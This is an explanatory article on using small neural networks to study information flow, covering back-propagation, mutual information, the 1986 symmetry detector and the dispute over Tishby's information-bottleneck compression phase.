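# Small neural networks as controlled systems for studying information flow

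## What a small controlled network is and how its information is measured

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes the result on. Large networks have billions of adjustable connections, too many for anyone to follow one by one. A small controlled network has few neurons and a fully specified task, and the experimenter sets its size, data, training and sometimes its internal wiring. The experimenter can inspect every input, neuron and connection in it.

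Researchers use these networks to study information flow, meaning how much of the input's information about the right answer remains at each stage of processing and which neurons carry it. They measure this information in bits, using information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. The formulas are short, but applying them to a network requires care.

### The digit classifier

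Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and has a label that gives the correct digit. Researchers conventionally use 60,000 of the images for training and the other 10,000 for testing, so memorising the training images does not improve a network's test score.

A typical small network for this task has three layers. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, used one with 784 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The inputs are the brightnesses of the 28 × 28 pixels. The 20 neurons between the input and the output form the hidden layer, and each of them receives all 784 inputs. Each of the 10 output neurons, one per digit, receives all 20 hidden values. There are therefore 784 × 20 = 15,680 connections into the hidden layer and 20 × 10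 = 200 out of it. Each connection has a weight, and each of the 30 hidden and output neurons has its own constant, called a bias, for a total of 15,910 adjustable numbers.

A neuron does its work in two steps. It multiplies each incoming value x by the weight w of that connection, adds up the products and adds the bias b:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies an activation function f to this sum to give the output y = f(a). Hintze and Adami used tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) has the same shape but runs from 0 to 1. Another common choice, ReLU, gives zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Without a bend in the activation function, two layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

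The weights start as small random numbers, so at first the answers are guesses. Training then reduces an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined it as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs y and the desired outputs d, over all outputs and all examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Their method, back-propagation, finds for every weight how fast E would change if that weight rose a little. It starts at the output. For a single example, the slope of E with respect to an output neuron's value is simply y − d. Multiplying this by the slope of the activation function, which for the logistic function is y(1 − y), gives the slope with respect to the neuron's weighted sum. Call that δ. A weight that brings the value x into this neuron then has the slope δx. For a hidden neuron, the procedure multiplies each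 δ in the next layer by the weight of the connection leading there and adds up the products. The result takes the place that y − d had at the output, and the same steps repeat, layer by layer, back to the input. Finally every weight moves a little against its own slope:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε, the learning rate, sets the step size. The training data specify a desired value for each output but none for the hidden neurons. Whatever a hidden neuron comes to represent is a by-product of reducing E, so researchers have to examine the network after training to find out what it is.

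The desired output for an image of a 3 is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the place for 3 and a 0 everywhere else. Many classifiers end with a function, softmax, that turns the ten weighted sums of the output layer into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. The output for the digit 3 is

y₃ = exp(a₃) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₉))

and the others follow the same form, so one can read the outputs as probabilities. A carelessly written 4 might give 0.90 for 4, 0.07 for 9, and crumbs for the rest. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output. With 0.40 for 4 and 0.35 for 9 the answer would still be 4, and the near-tie would leave no trace in it. Hintze and Adami did without softmax. Their ten outputs each lie between −1 and 1 and do not add up to anything in particular, but the largest still wins.

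Such networks read digits fairly well. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, trained networks of the same 784-20-10 shape with softmax outputs and got about 94% of the test images right. Hintze and Adami trained theirs to 96%, which took 43 passes through the training images. Hanada (2026), in the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, used two hidden layers of only four neurons each and got just over 80%. Hanada also gives about 90% for a network with no hidden layer, 95–98% for one with a few hundred hidden neurons, and over 99% for networks designed for images. So 20 hidden neurons gain only about four percentage points over none, and forcing every image through four numbers seems to lose more accuracy than the extra layers add.

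A confusion matrix shows which digits a network misreads, which a single accuracy figure can't show. It is a table with a row for each true digit and a column for each answer, and each cell counts the images of that digit that received that answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so a perfect network has zeros everywhere else. An untrained network's counts spread over the whole table. Hanada's four-neuron network did worst on the digit 5, with under 60% right. It also read some 9s as 0 or 6, which Hanada attributes partly to the handwriting.

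### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

The confusion matrix also contains what one needs to measure the network as a communication channel, with the true digit going in and the answer coming out. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, set out the standard definitions. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it:

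H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely digits have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and this is the amount a perfect digit classifier has to transmit. The 784 pixels contain vastly more than that, such as the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen, but none of it counts towards the 3.32 bits unless it helps to identify the digit.

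Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about X as X does about Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

If a classifier gets 94% of the examples of each digit right and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong answers, its answer leaves 0.52 bits of uncertainty about the true digit. Of this, 0.33 bits is uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and 0.06 × log₂ 9 = 0.19 bits is uncertainty about which digit it was if not. The network therefore transmits 3.32 − 0.52 = 2.80 bits. If instead every misread 4 comes out as a 9, every misread 9 as a 4, and the other digits pair off in the same way, accuracy is still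 94%, but the second term is zero and the network transmits 2.99 bits. A network whose answer is always one digit too high, with 0 for a 9, has zero accuracy but transmits all 3.32 bits, because mutual information measures how well the answers distinguish the digits, regardless of whether they are correct.

The third tool concerns what happens along the way. When Z depends on X only through Y, as in the chain X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality holds:

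I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z together have about X can be split in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) or as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar again means "once this is known". In a chain, Z adds nothing once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The remaining term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. For a digit classifier it gives

I(digit; answer) ≤ I(digit; hidden layer) ≤ I(digit; image) ≤ 3.32 bits

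No layer can add information about the digit that the layer before it has lost. Later layers are more useful for reading off the answer because they change the form of the information. The image already contains nearly everything there is to know about which digit it shows, but this is scattered over hundreds of pixels, and the layers reorganise it so that a weighted sum can pick out the answer. Since the information cannot increase from one layer to the next, any rise in an estimate of it comes from the way it is measured. For this reason, *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction* (2026), which plots estimated information across the layers of several networks, treats the curves as diagnostics of how each layer organises its information rather than as exact measurements of flow.

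### Why researchers keep the networks small

The formulas require probabilities, and the safest way to get a probability is to count every case. A task with 12 yes-or-no inputs has 4,096 possible patterns, and a computer can run all of them through a network in an instant. But with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size, so the 70,000 real ones are only a sample. Experimenters tend to choose tiny artificial tasks when they want exact figures, and use MNIST and estimate the figures when they want something closer to a practical problem.

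In a layer of 20 hidden neurons, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups to search for the one that carries the answer. Hintze and Adami tested all of them, which took about 24 hours on a desktop computer. Each additional neuron doubles the work, so the same computer would need nearly three years for 30 neurons, and the search is infeasible for 100.

Training also takes little compute, so researchers can train the same network many times. *Doing the impossible* (Hodas and Stinis, 2018) uses MNIST because it is hard enough that poorly trained networks do badly on it, and small enough to run many configurations on one graphics processor. Repetition matters because training starts from random weights, so the structure of a single network may be due to chance.

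Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, used numbers of this kind to test whether a network's connections are enough to identify which digit an output neuron stands for after the neurons have been shuffled. Lässig generated 1,000 networks for each of three conditions: untrained, trained in the standard way, and trained with dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the hidden neurons (here a fifth) at each training step. Lässig then trained a second network on 800 of these networks to identify the digit from the similarities between the output neurons' weights, and tested it on the other 200. It was right 10% of the time for untrained networks, which is chance, about 25% after standard training and about 75% after dropout. The two kinds of trained network classified digits almost equally well and differed only in the use of dropout, so dropout is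 the only candidate cause of the gap between them.

Maksimov and colleagues isolated a factor in another way, by training a 784-20-10 network, copying out its weights and adding random noise to the hidden neurons' outputs. At the highest intensity they report, noise that didn't depend on the size of each output reduced accuracy from about 94% to 31.6%. Noise of the same intensity that scaled with the size of the output reduced it to 47.8%. The weights were identical in both cases, so neither training nor luck can explain the difference. Small networks are useful because they allow this sort of control, whether or not the findings carry over to larger ones.

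### The symmetry detector of 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a network small enough to check by hand in their 1986 paper. It has six inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be on when the input pattern is symmetric, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. For example, 101101 is symmetric and 100101 is not. Eight of the 64 possible patterns are symmetric, because the first three digits can be anything and they determine the last three.

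Direct connections from the inputs to the output cannot detect the symmetry on their own. Each input is on in half of the symmetric patterns and half of the others, so it gives no evidence by itself, and adding the six inputs together doesn't help. The network needs hidden units (the 1986 term for neurons), and two are enough. With two, it has 17 weights and biases. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 patterns.

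The solution pairs the first input with the last, the second with the fifth, and the third with the fourth. For a given hidden unit, the two weights in a pair are equal in size and opposite in sign. The contributions of a pair cancel if both inputs are on, and are zero if both are off. A symmetric pattern therefore gives the hidden unit a total of zero before the bias is added. The bias is negative, so the unit stays off.

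The sizes of the weights keep a non-symmetric pattern from cancelling by accident. In the trained network, the weights of the three pairs are about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, close to a ratio of 1:2:4. If the three weights were equal, a mismatch in one pair could cancel an opposite mismatch in another, and the network would classify the pattern as symmetric. A ratio of 1:2:3 would fail too, since 1 + 2 = 3. With 1:2:4, the largest weight exceeds the sum of the other two. As with the places of a binary number, each of the eight possible left halves produces a different sum, which only its mirror image on the right can balance. In the trained network, a non-symmetric pattern leaves a total of at least about 3.4 in absolute value.

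That total can be positive or negative, and a unit turns on only when its total is positive. The second hidden unit has the same weights with all signs reversed, so it receives a positive total whenever the first receives a negative one. The output neuron has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit, so it is on when both hidden units are off and turns off when either is on.

Reversing a pattern, so that 110100 becomes 001011, changes the sign of the total. The 56 non-symmetric patterns therefore divide evenly between the two hidden units. If we treat each unit as either on or off, a table can describe the whole network.

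| Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Number of patterns | Symmetric? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 28 | no | off |
| off | on | 28 | no | off |
| off | off | 8 | yes | on |

In a longer report on the same work, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams call this solution more elegant than what they had previously considered, and describe a second run that reached the same arrangement after 1,208 sweeps. They also warn that hidden units are usually harder to interpret than these, especially when a network has more hidden units than the task requires.

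Training does not find this arrangement every time. An online code project, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the same layout from 30 random starts, with inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Of the 30 networks, 20 classified all 64 inputs correctly, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 pattern. The other 10 got stuck, including 4 that answered "not symmetric" every time. This fits a remark in the 1986 paper that training got stuck in poor solutions only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few extra neurons makes training more reliable but the result harder to interpret.

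### Counting the bits

With all 64 patterns in view there is nothing to estimate. The answer is "symmetric" with probability 1/8, so its entropy is

H = (1/8) log₂ 8 + (7/8) log₂ (8/7) = 0.375 + 0.169 = 0.54 bits

This is less than the full bit of a fair coin because one can usually guess "not symmetric" and be right.

Now suppose an observer can read only hidden unit A. In 28 of the 64 patterns it is on, the pattern is certainly not symmetric, and no uncertainty remains. In the other 36 it is off, and those consist of the 8 symmetric patterns and the 28 that belong to unit B. The chance of symmetry there is 8/36 = 2/9, which leaves

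(2/9) log₂ (9/2) + (7/9) log₂ (9/7) = 0.76 bits

Averaged over all patterns, the remaining uncertainty is (36/64) × 0.76 = 0.43 bits. Unit A alone therefore carries 0.54 − 0.43 = 0.11 bits about the answer, and the same calculation gives the same amount for unit B. Together the two units determine the answer completely, so they carry 0.54 bits, well over twice what either carries alone.

The same table shows how much information each layer discards. The input has 6 bits of entropy, one for each digit of the pattern. The hidden pair has three possible states, with probabilities 28/64, 28/64 and 8/64, so it carries 1.42 bits about the input. The output carries 0.54 bits about the input. Information about the input shrinks at each step, as the data processing inequality allows, while information about the correct answer stays at 0.54 bits.

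Synergy is information available only from several neurons read together. Redundancy is information available from more than one neuron separately. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the pure cases. If two neurons each give the same one bit about a stimulus, reading them together still gives only one bit, all of it redundant. If each neuron gives nothing separately but the two give one bit together, as when the stimulus depends on whether their states differ, that bit is all synergy.

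The hidden units of the symmetry detector show both synergy and redundancy. Together they provide 0.54 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.32 bits more than the sum of what each provides alone. Timme and colleagues show that this difference is synergy minus redundancy, so the two can mask each other, and separating them requires a further definition. Williams and Beer proposed one in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For each possible answer, their measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two neurons provide about it, and the average of these is the redundancy. Units A and B are mirror images and provide equal amounts, so all 0.11 bits count as redundant, and the synergy is 0.43 bits. The units respond to entirely different patterns, but they can still be redundant because the measure concerns information about the answer, and activity in either unit implies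 "not symmetric". Timme and colleagues found that rival measures of synergy and redundancy give different results on the same data, and they decline to name any of them the correct one.

### Knocking out a neuron

Reading a neuron's activity shows what information it carries. To find out whether the network depends on that neuron, researchers use a knockout, a term from genetics: they disable the neuron and see what the network can no longer do. Holding unit A at zero makes the output depend on B alone. The network still classifies the 28 patterns that turn B on and the 8 symmetric patterns correctly. The 28 patterns that used to turn A on now leave both units off, so the output wrongly comes on. Accuracy falls from 64 out of 64 to 36 out of 64, or 56%.

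That is less accurate than always answering "not symmetric", which would be right for 56 patterns, or 87.5%. But the damaged network transmits 0.11 bits about the answer, while a constant reply transmits none.

The value at which the neuron is held also matters. If A is fixed at 1 instead of 0, the output never comes on, accuracy is 87.5%, and the information is zero. Hintze and Adami held their tanh neurons at zero, as the closest thing to removing them. Random values would have kept sending noise through the network, and a fixed 1 or −1 would have done nothing to a neuron already at that value.

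Knocking out a neuron can fail to reveal that it carries information. If two neurons are copies of each other and the next layer needs only one of them, knocking out either one changes no answers. Hintze and Adami point out that the opposite error also occurs, because noise in a neuron that carries no information can still disturb the output.

The figures for the symmetry detector also depend on treating its hidden units as switches, although their real outputs are graded. With weights in the exact ratio 1:2:4, the total at unit A takes 15 different values and is zero only for the symmetric patterns. An observer who reads A's output precisely can therefore tell from that unit alone whether the pattern is symmetric. A then carries the full 0.54 bits, B adds nothing, and the synergy becomes redundancy. A's information about the input also rises from 0.99 bits to 3.70, even though the network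 is unchanged. An observer may thus be able to read far more from a neuron than the next neuron can use. Here, the output neuron cannot detect symmetry from A alone, because the symmetric patterns fall in the middle of A's range and a neuron with an S-shaped response curve can respond to high values or to low ones, but never only to those in between.

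## The claim that networks learn by fitting and then compressing, 2015–2017

The symmetry detector discards most of the information in its input but keeps everything relevant to the answer. Between 2015 and 2017, Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and two of his students argued that deep networks, which have several hidden layers, do well on examples outside their training data because they discard input information in this way. They also claimed that this discarding takes up most of the training time. Their main evidence came from networks with a few hundred connections.

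### The information bottleneck

The theory began outside neural networks. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to summarise a signal without losing what matters in it. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but preserves the words. The transcript would be useless for identifying the speaker. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable, Y, which could be the words or the speaker's identity.

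If X is the signal and T the summary, the best summary minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits that T retains about the signal. In a network, it favours a layer that responds the same way to many different inputs. The second term counts the bits that T retains about the answer Y. Because it is subtracted, it favours a layer that responds differently to inputs with different answers. The constant β weights the second term, so an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about the answer. At β = 0 the best summary puts every input in a single class, and as β grows, more detail is worth keeping.

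The symmetry detector's bit counts illustrate the formula. A full copy of its input scores 6 − 0.54β, the hidden pair 1.42 − 0.54β, the output 0.54 − 0.54β, and a constant 0. Lower is better, so the constant is best when β is below 1 and the output is best when β is above 1. There is no gradual trade-off because the input completely determines the answer. With some randomness in the answer, which a gradual trade-off requires, each value of β has its own best pair of I(X;T) and I(T;Y). These pairs form the information curve, which shows the most any summary can retain about Y for a given amount retained about X.

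### The information plane

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied this to networks by treating each layer as a summary of the input. Each layer receives its values only from the layer before, so the layers form a chain that obeys the data processing inequality. The inequality is guaranteed only if the summary T is the state of the whole layer. A single neuron does not determine the next layer, so information missing from that neuron can still reach the next layer through other neurons.

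Treating the layer as one variable also makes it possible to compare networks of very different design. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding, so two layers whose neurons divide up the same information in different ways get the same two numbers. But these numbers do not measure how easily the next layer can use the information. A layer that has sorted the images by digit gets the same numbers as one that holds the same information in scrambled form.

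The information plane plots each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The data processing inequality means that a layer can never lie to the right of the previous layer or above it. The symmetry detector's input is at (6, 0.54), its hidden pair at (1.42, 0.54) and its output at (0.54, 0.54), so these points lie on a horizontal line. Each layer traces a path through the plane when it is measured repeatedly during training. The 2015 paper contains no measurements, and its plot shows a hypothetical network.

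### The experiment of 2017

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) supplied the measurements. Its task has 12 binary inputs representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and all 4,096 input patterns are equally likely. The correct answer is yes or no and doesn't change when the sphere is rotated, so the patterns fall into 64 groups whose members share the same answer. A layer that preserved only the group would need at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

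To produce the labels, the authors computed a number f(x) for each pattern that is the same for every rotation of it, and compared this number with a threshold θ. They then softened the threshold to make the label slightly random:

p(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ)))

They set θ so that about half the labels were 1, and made γ large enough for the input to carry roughly 0.99 bits of information about the label. Less than one of the input's 12 bits is therefore relevant to the label.

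The standard network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, with tanh activations except in the final layer, which used the logistic function. For the plots comparing amounts of training data, the authors used widths of 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 instead. The second set of widths gives 120 + 80 + 48 + 24 + 8 + 2 = 282 connections, the figure in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), which brought the work to a wider audience.

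They trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for large networks. It estimates the slope of the error from a small random batch of examples, adjusts the weights, and repeats with the next batch. Training ran for up to 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The error measure was cross-entropy, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It included no term that penalised large weights or rewarded simplicity. The authors repeated each measurement with 50 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random choice of training patterns.

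### From activations to bits

To count states, the authors divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and replaced each activation with the number of its interval. The state of a five-neuron layer became a list of five whole numbers. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and recorded which list each one produced.

A given pattern always produces the same list, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) is simply the entropy of the lists, H(T). If n patterns share a list, each of them leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty about which pattern it was. Averaging over all the lists t gives

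I(X;T) = 12 − Σ (nₜ/4096) log₂ nₜ

I(X;T) is highest, at 12 bits, when every pattern has its own list. If the patterns share lists in pairs, it is 11 bits. With 64 lists of 64 patterns each, it is 6 bits, and with only two lists of equal size, it is 1 bit. A fall in I(X;T) during training means that more patterns now share a list.

I(T;Y) is H(Y), about 1 bit, minus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the list is known. That uncertainty is calculated by averaging the label probabilities of all the patterns that share a list. I(T;Y) cannot exceed the 0.99 bits that the input carries about the label. Suppose again that patterns share lists in pairs. If both members of every pair nearly always have the same label, merging them loses almost no information about the label. If a tenth of the pairs combine a clear yes with a clear no, each of those pairs leaves a full bit of uncertainty,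 and I(T;Y) drops to about 0.89 bits. The harm done by compression therefore depends on which patterns merge. The calculation covers all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training, so I(T;Y) also reflects how well the network generalises.

The intervals matter near the ends of the range. Activations of 0.50 and 0.55 fall into different intervals, while 0.94 and 0.99 fall into the same one, although the network works with the exact values. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, later argued that grouping activations into intervals accounts for much of the measured compression. Other researchers turned to networks with discrete activations, such as those in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026).

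### Two phases

At the start of training, when the weights were random, the first layers held most of the information about both input and label, and the deeper layers had lost much of it. Over the first few hundred epochs, every layer gained information about the label, so the points rose in the plane. After about 350 of the 10,000 epochs, the paths bent to the left as the layers began to lose information about the input. This compression phase lasted for the rest of training, more than 95% of the epochs.

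The rise was expected, because reducing the cross-entropy error increases the information about the label. The authors described the fall as surprising and its explanation as their main result. The networks' weights grew during training, so weakening connections couldn't explain the fall.

The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended close together, so the pattern does not depend on one particular set of starting weights. It also appeared, with faster compression, when the rule to be learned was a committee machine, in which several simple units vote on the answer and which lacks the symmetry of the sphere. These results are evidence that the two phases are not specific to one task, but all of the paper's information measurements used small networks and the same counting method.

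### Noise as the cause of compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. For each layer, they compared the average slope of the error with its variation from batch to batch. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average was much larger than the variation, so the batches moved the weights in similar directions. After about 350 epochs, in what they called the diffusion phase, the variation was much larger, and the weights moved almost at random. The switch happened at the same time as the leftward bend in the information plane.

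Their explanation is that once the error is small, the weight updates have little consistent direction and depend mostly on the differences between batches. The weights then move randomly among settings that keep the error low. Such a process tends towards the most spread-out (highest-entropy) distribution that the constraint allows. They inferred that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains given the layer. Since H(X) is fixed at 12 bits, I(X;T) must then fall.

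The last inference is the weak one, because it moves from entropy over the weights the network might have to H(X|T), which measures uncertainty about the input it has received. The paper doesn't derive the second from the first, and refers to a rigorous analysis elsewhere.

The timing is suggestive but does not show that the diffusion phase causes compression. A revised version of the study in Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adds a better test. Changing the batch size moved the start of the diffusion phase, and the start of compression moved with it, in a roughly linear relationship. This links the two events more closely, but both could still simply follow from the error levelling off, and none of these runs removed the noise altogether.

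### Compression and generalisation

The claim that attracted most attention was that compression makes networks generalise. Its theoretical basis goes back to the 2015 paper. If a layer distinguishes K classes of input, an estimate of its label information from n training examples can be wrong by an amount on the order of

K |Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky took K to be about 2 to the power I(X;T), so that every bit of compression halves the possible error. On the sphere task, 85% of the patterns is about 3,480 examples. If we ignore the unknown constant in the formula, a layer that keeps all 12 bits could be wrong by about 139 bits, which is no guarantee at all for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. For a layer that keeps 3 bits the figure is 0.27.

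They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". The formula supports a weaker claim, because it only limits the worst case. When the limit is useless, the network has no guarantee of generalising, but it may generalise anyway. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis gives a similar, later limit, under which M bits of compression have the same effect as multiplying the training data by 2ᴹ. A caveat applies to this limit and to the whole approach, because the network uses the same training examples to learn how to group inputs. This can itself lead to considerable overfitting, in which the network fits accidents of its training data.

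With 85% of the patterns in the training set, information about the label mostly kept rising during compression, as the theory suggests. With only 5%, or about 205 patterns, both phases still occurred, but compression significantly reduced the information about the label. The authors interpreted this as overfitting, which can be avoided by stopping the training early. Whether compression accompanied better or worse generalisation therefore depended on the amount of training data. A comparison with networks that learn the same task without compressing would help to settle whether compression improves generalisation, but the paper doesn't include one.

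Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also tested whether the trained layers were as efficient as the theory allows. For each layer, they used the label probabilities for each of its states to calculate the ideal assignment of inputs to states at many values of β, then picked the β whose ideal assignment was closest to the network's. Five layers lay very close to the information curve, and the slope of the curve at each point matched the β they had found. β fell from layer to layer, so the deeper layers discarded more detail. This test is more demanding than watching points drift to the left, though it relies on the same 30 intervals. It also examines only the end of training, so it would not show that random noise had brought the layers there.

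### More layers and single neurons

The paper also claimed that the main benefit of extra hidden layers is faster training. It compared networks with one to six hidden layers, trained on 80% of the patterns, again with 50 runs of each. The network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the network with six had all the relevant information within 400.

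Their explanation is based on diffusion. The time a random process needs grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so several small compressions are much quicker than one large one. In suitable units, a single compression of 10 takes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 steps, while five successive compressions of 2 take 5 × e², or about 37. The measured gain was far smaller. In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv found that the number of training steps needed for 98% accuracy was proportional to 1/k^1.8, where k is the number of layers, which makes five layers about 19 times as fast as one. A deeper network also has more weights and can compute more complicated functions, and the comparison doesn't separate these advantages from compression.

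Finally, the authors found very little correlation between the incoming weights of different neurons in the same layer, and their 50 networks reached nearly the same points in the plane from different random starts. They inferred that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well, and that trying to interpret single weights or neurons "can be meaningless".

This claim does not follow from the information plane. Any reversible transformation of a layer leaves its position in the plane unchanged, so the position does not show what individual neurons do, and two networks at the same point may have identical neurons or entirely different ones. The symmetry detector is a counterexample to a general version of the claim, since most of cybertronai's successful runs reached the same pattern of weights, in which each hidden unit has a clear role. The weight correlations are more direct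 evidence, but they show only that the neurons in a layer differ from each other, and each could still have a clear role.

### The step to larger networks

The authors expected larger networks to show the same behaviour, with even sharper transitions between the phases, because they considered the phases to be statistical properties of a large collection of parts. The comparison is with physics, where water has a definite freezing point only when there are many molecules, because random fluctuations average out as the number of molecules grows. The argument assumes that the weights of a large network behave like such a collection, which the paper does not show.

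Their only evidence from a practical problem was a network trained on MNIST, which showed the same switch from drift to diffusion in the slopes of the error. They considered this switch sufficient for compression, but did not measure the information in the layers, which would have required estimating it from samples. If diffusion does not cause compression, the MNIST result is not evidence of compression. They were more careful elsewhere in the paper, writing that the two phases seemed to be a general property of this kind of training but needed to be verified on larger problems.

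By September 2017 Tishby was more confident, telling Quanta Magazine that he was "completely convinced" the phenomenon was general. The magazine reported that in new experiments, not included in the paper, he and Shwartz-Ziv had seen both phases in MNIST networks with 330,000 connections, with a sharper transition than in the small networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 back-propagation paper, wrote to Tishby that the idea might answer "a really major puzzle". *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of the work that followed, attributes much of the interest to the prospect of seeing from a chart why a network generalises well.

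## Why the compression phase was disputed, 2018–2019

The 2017 experiment led to three claims: networks first fit and then compress, compression makes them generalise, and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. Saxe and colleagues tested these claims by changing one part of the experiment at a time. They presented the results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018 and published an updated version in 2019.

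Saxe et al. first repeated the original experiment with the original code, using the same tanh network, 4,096 patterns and 30 intervals. Both phases appeared, so the dispute was only about why the curves bend.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

In the next test, every layer except the last used ReLU instead of tanh. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so it has no obvious range to divide into intervals. After training the network, Saxe and colleagues found the largest activation any neuron had reached during training and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal intervals. With these intervals, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, yet the network still generalised well.

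To check that this wasn't specific to a tiny task, they trained larger networks on MNIST, with layers of 784, 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons. They used kernel density estimation, which treats each activation as blurred by a little random noise and calculates the information from how much the blurred points overlap. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network did so only in its final layer, which used S-shaped (sigmoid) neurons. Because of the computation required, these results come from a single training run each. They are therefore weaker evidence than the results on the small task, where the same contrast appeared with the same estimator, averaged over 50 runs.

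Two other activation functions fitted the pattern. Softsign, which saturates (levels off) at both ends like tanh but more gently, produced modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU that keeps rising, produced none. Compression seemed to depend on whether a neuron's output saturates in both directions.

### One neuron and 30 intervals

A single neuron can show how saturation produces the effect. Its input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is tanh(wx). If we sort the output into the same 30 intervals as in the 2017 experiment, the measured information about the input is again the entropy of the intervals. The top interval starts at 14/15, which tanh reaches when wx is 1.68. The output therefore falls in one of the two end intervals when x is further from zero than 1.68/w. The table gives the results for five weights, along with those for a ReLU neuron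 measured with intervals of the same width.

| Weight w | tanh outputs in the two end intervals | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

When the weight w is tiny, all the tanh outputs lie in the two intervals on either side of zero, so the measurement gives only the sign of x, which is 1 bit. As w grows, the outputs spread over the whole range, and the entropy approaches its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. When w is larger still, the outputs gather near −1 and 1, and the entropy falls back towards 1 bit. The neuron still gives a different output for every x, but many of these outputs are now so close together that they fall in the same interval.

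A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of the inputs, whatever the weight. As the weight grows, the outputs for the other half spread without limit. Once they cover many intervals, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit of information.

Training moves a network down this table, because weights start small and grow. The weights of a tanh network have to grow, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and a network with small weights can compute little more than a weighted sum. Saxe and colleagues plotted the activations during training and found that those in the last three layers of the tanh network ended up at the two extremes. Saturation is another reason training is so slow during the compression phase. The slope of a saturated tanh neuron is nearly zero, so back-propagation passes hardly any error signal through it.

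Saxe and colleagues produced the most direct evidence by moving only the boundaries of the intervals, leaving the tanh network and its training unchanged. They spaced the boundaries evenly along each neuron's weighted sum instead of its output, which made the output intervals much narrower near −1 and 1. With this change, compression disappeared from most layers.

### Training without randomness

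If random differences between batches cause compression, removing them should prevent it. Full-batch training removes them by calculating each weight update from all the training examples, so only the starting weights are random.

The tanh network compressed about as strongly with full-batch training as with random batches, and the ReLU network didn't compress with either. Random batches are therefore not necessary for the measured compression. They could still influence how much a network compresses, but they can't be the main cause in these networks.

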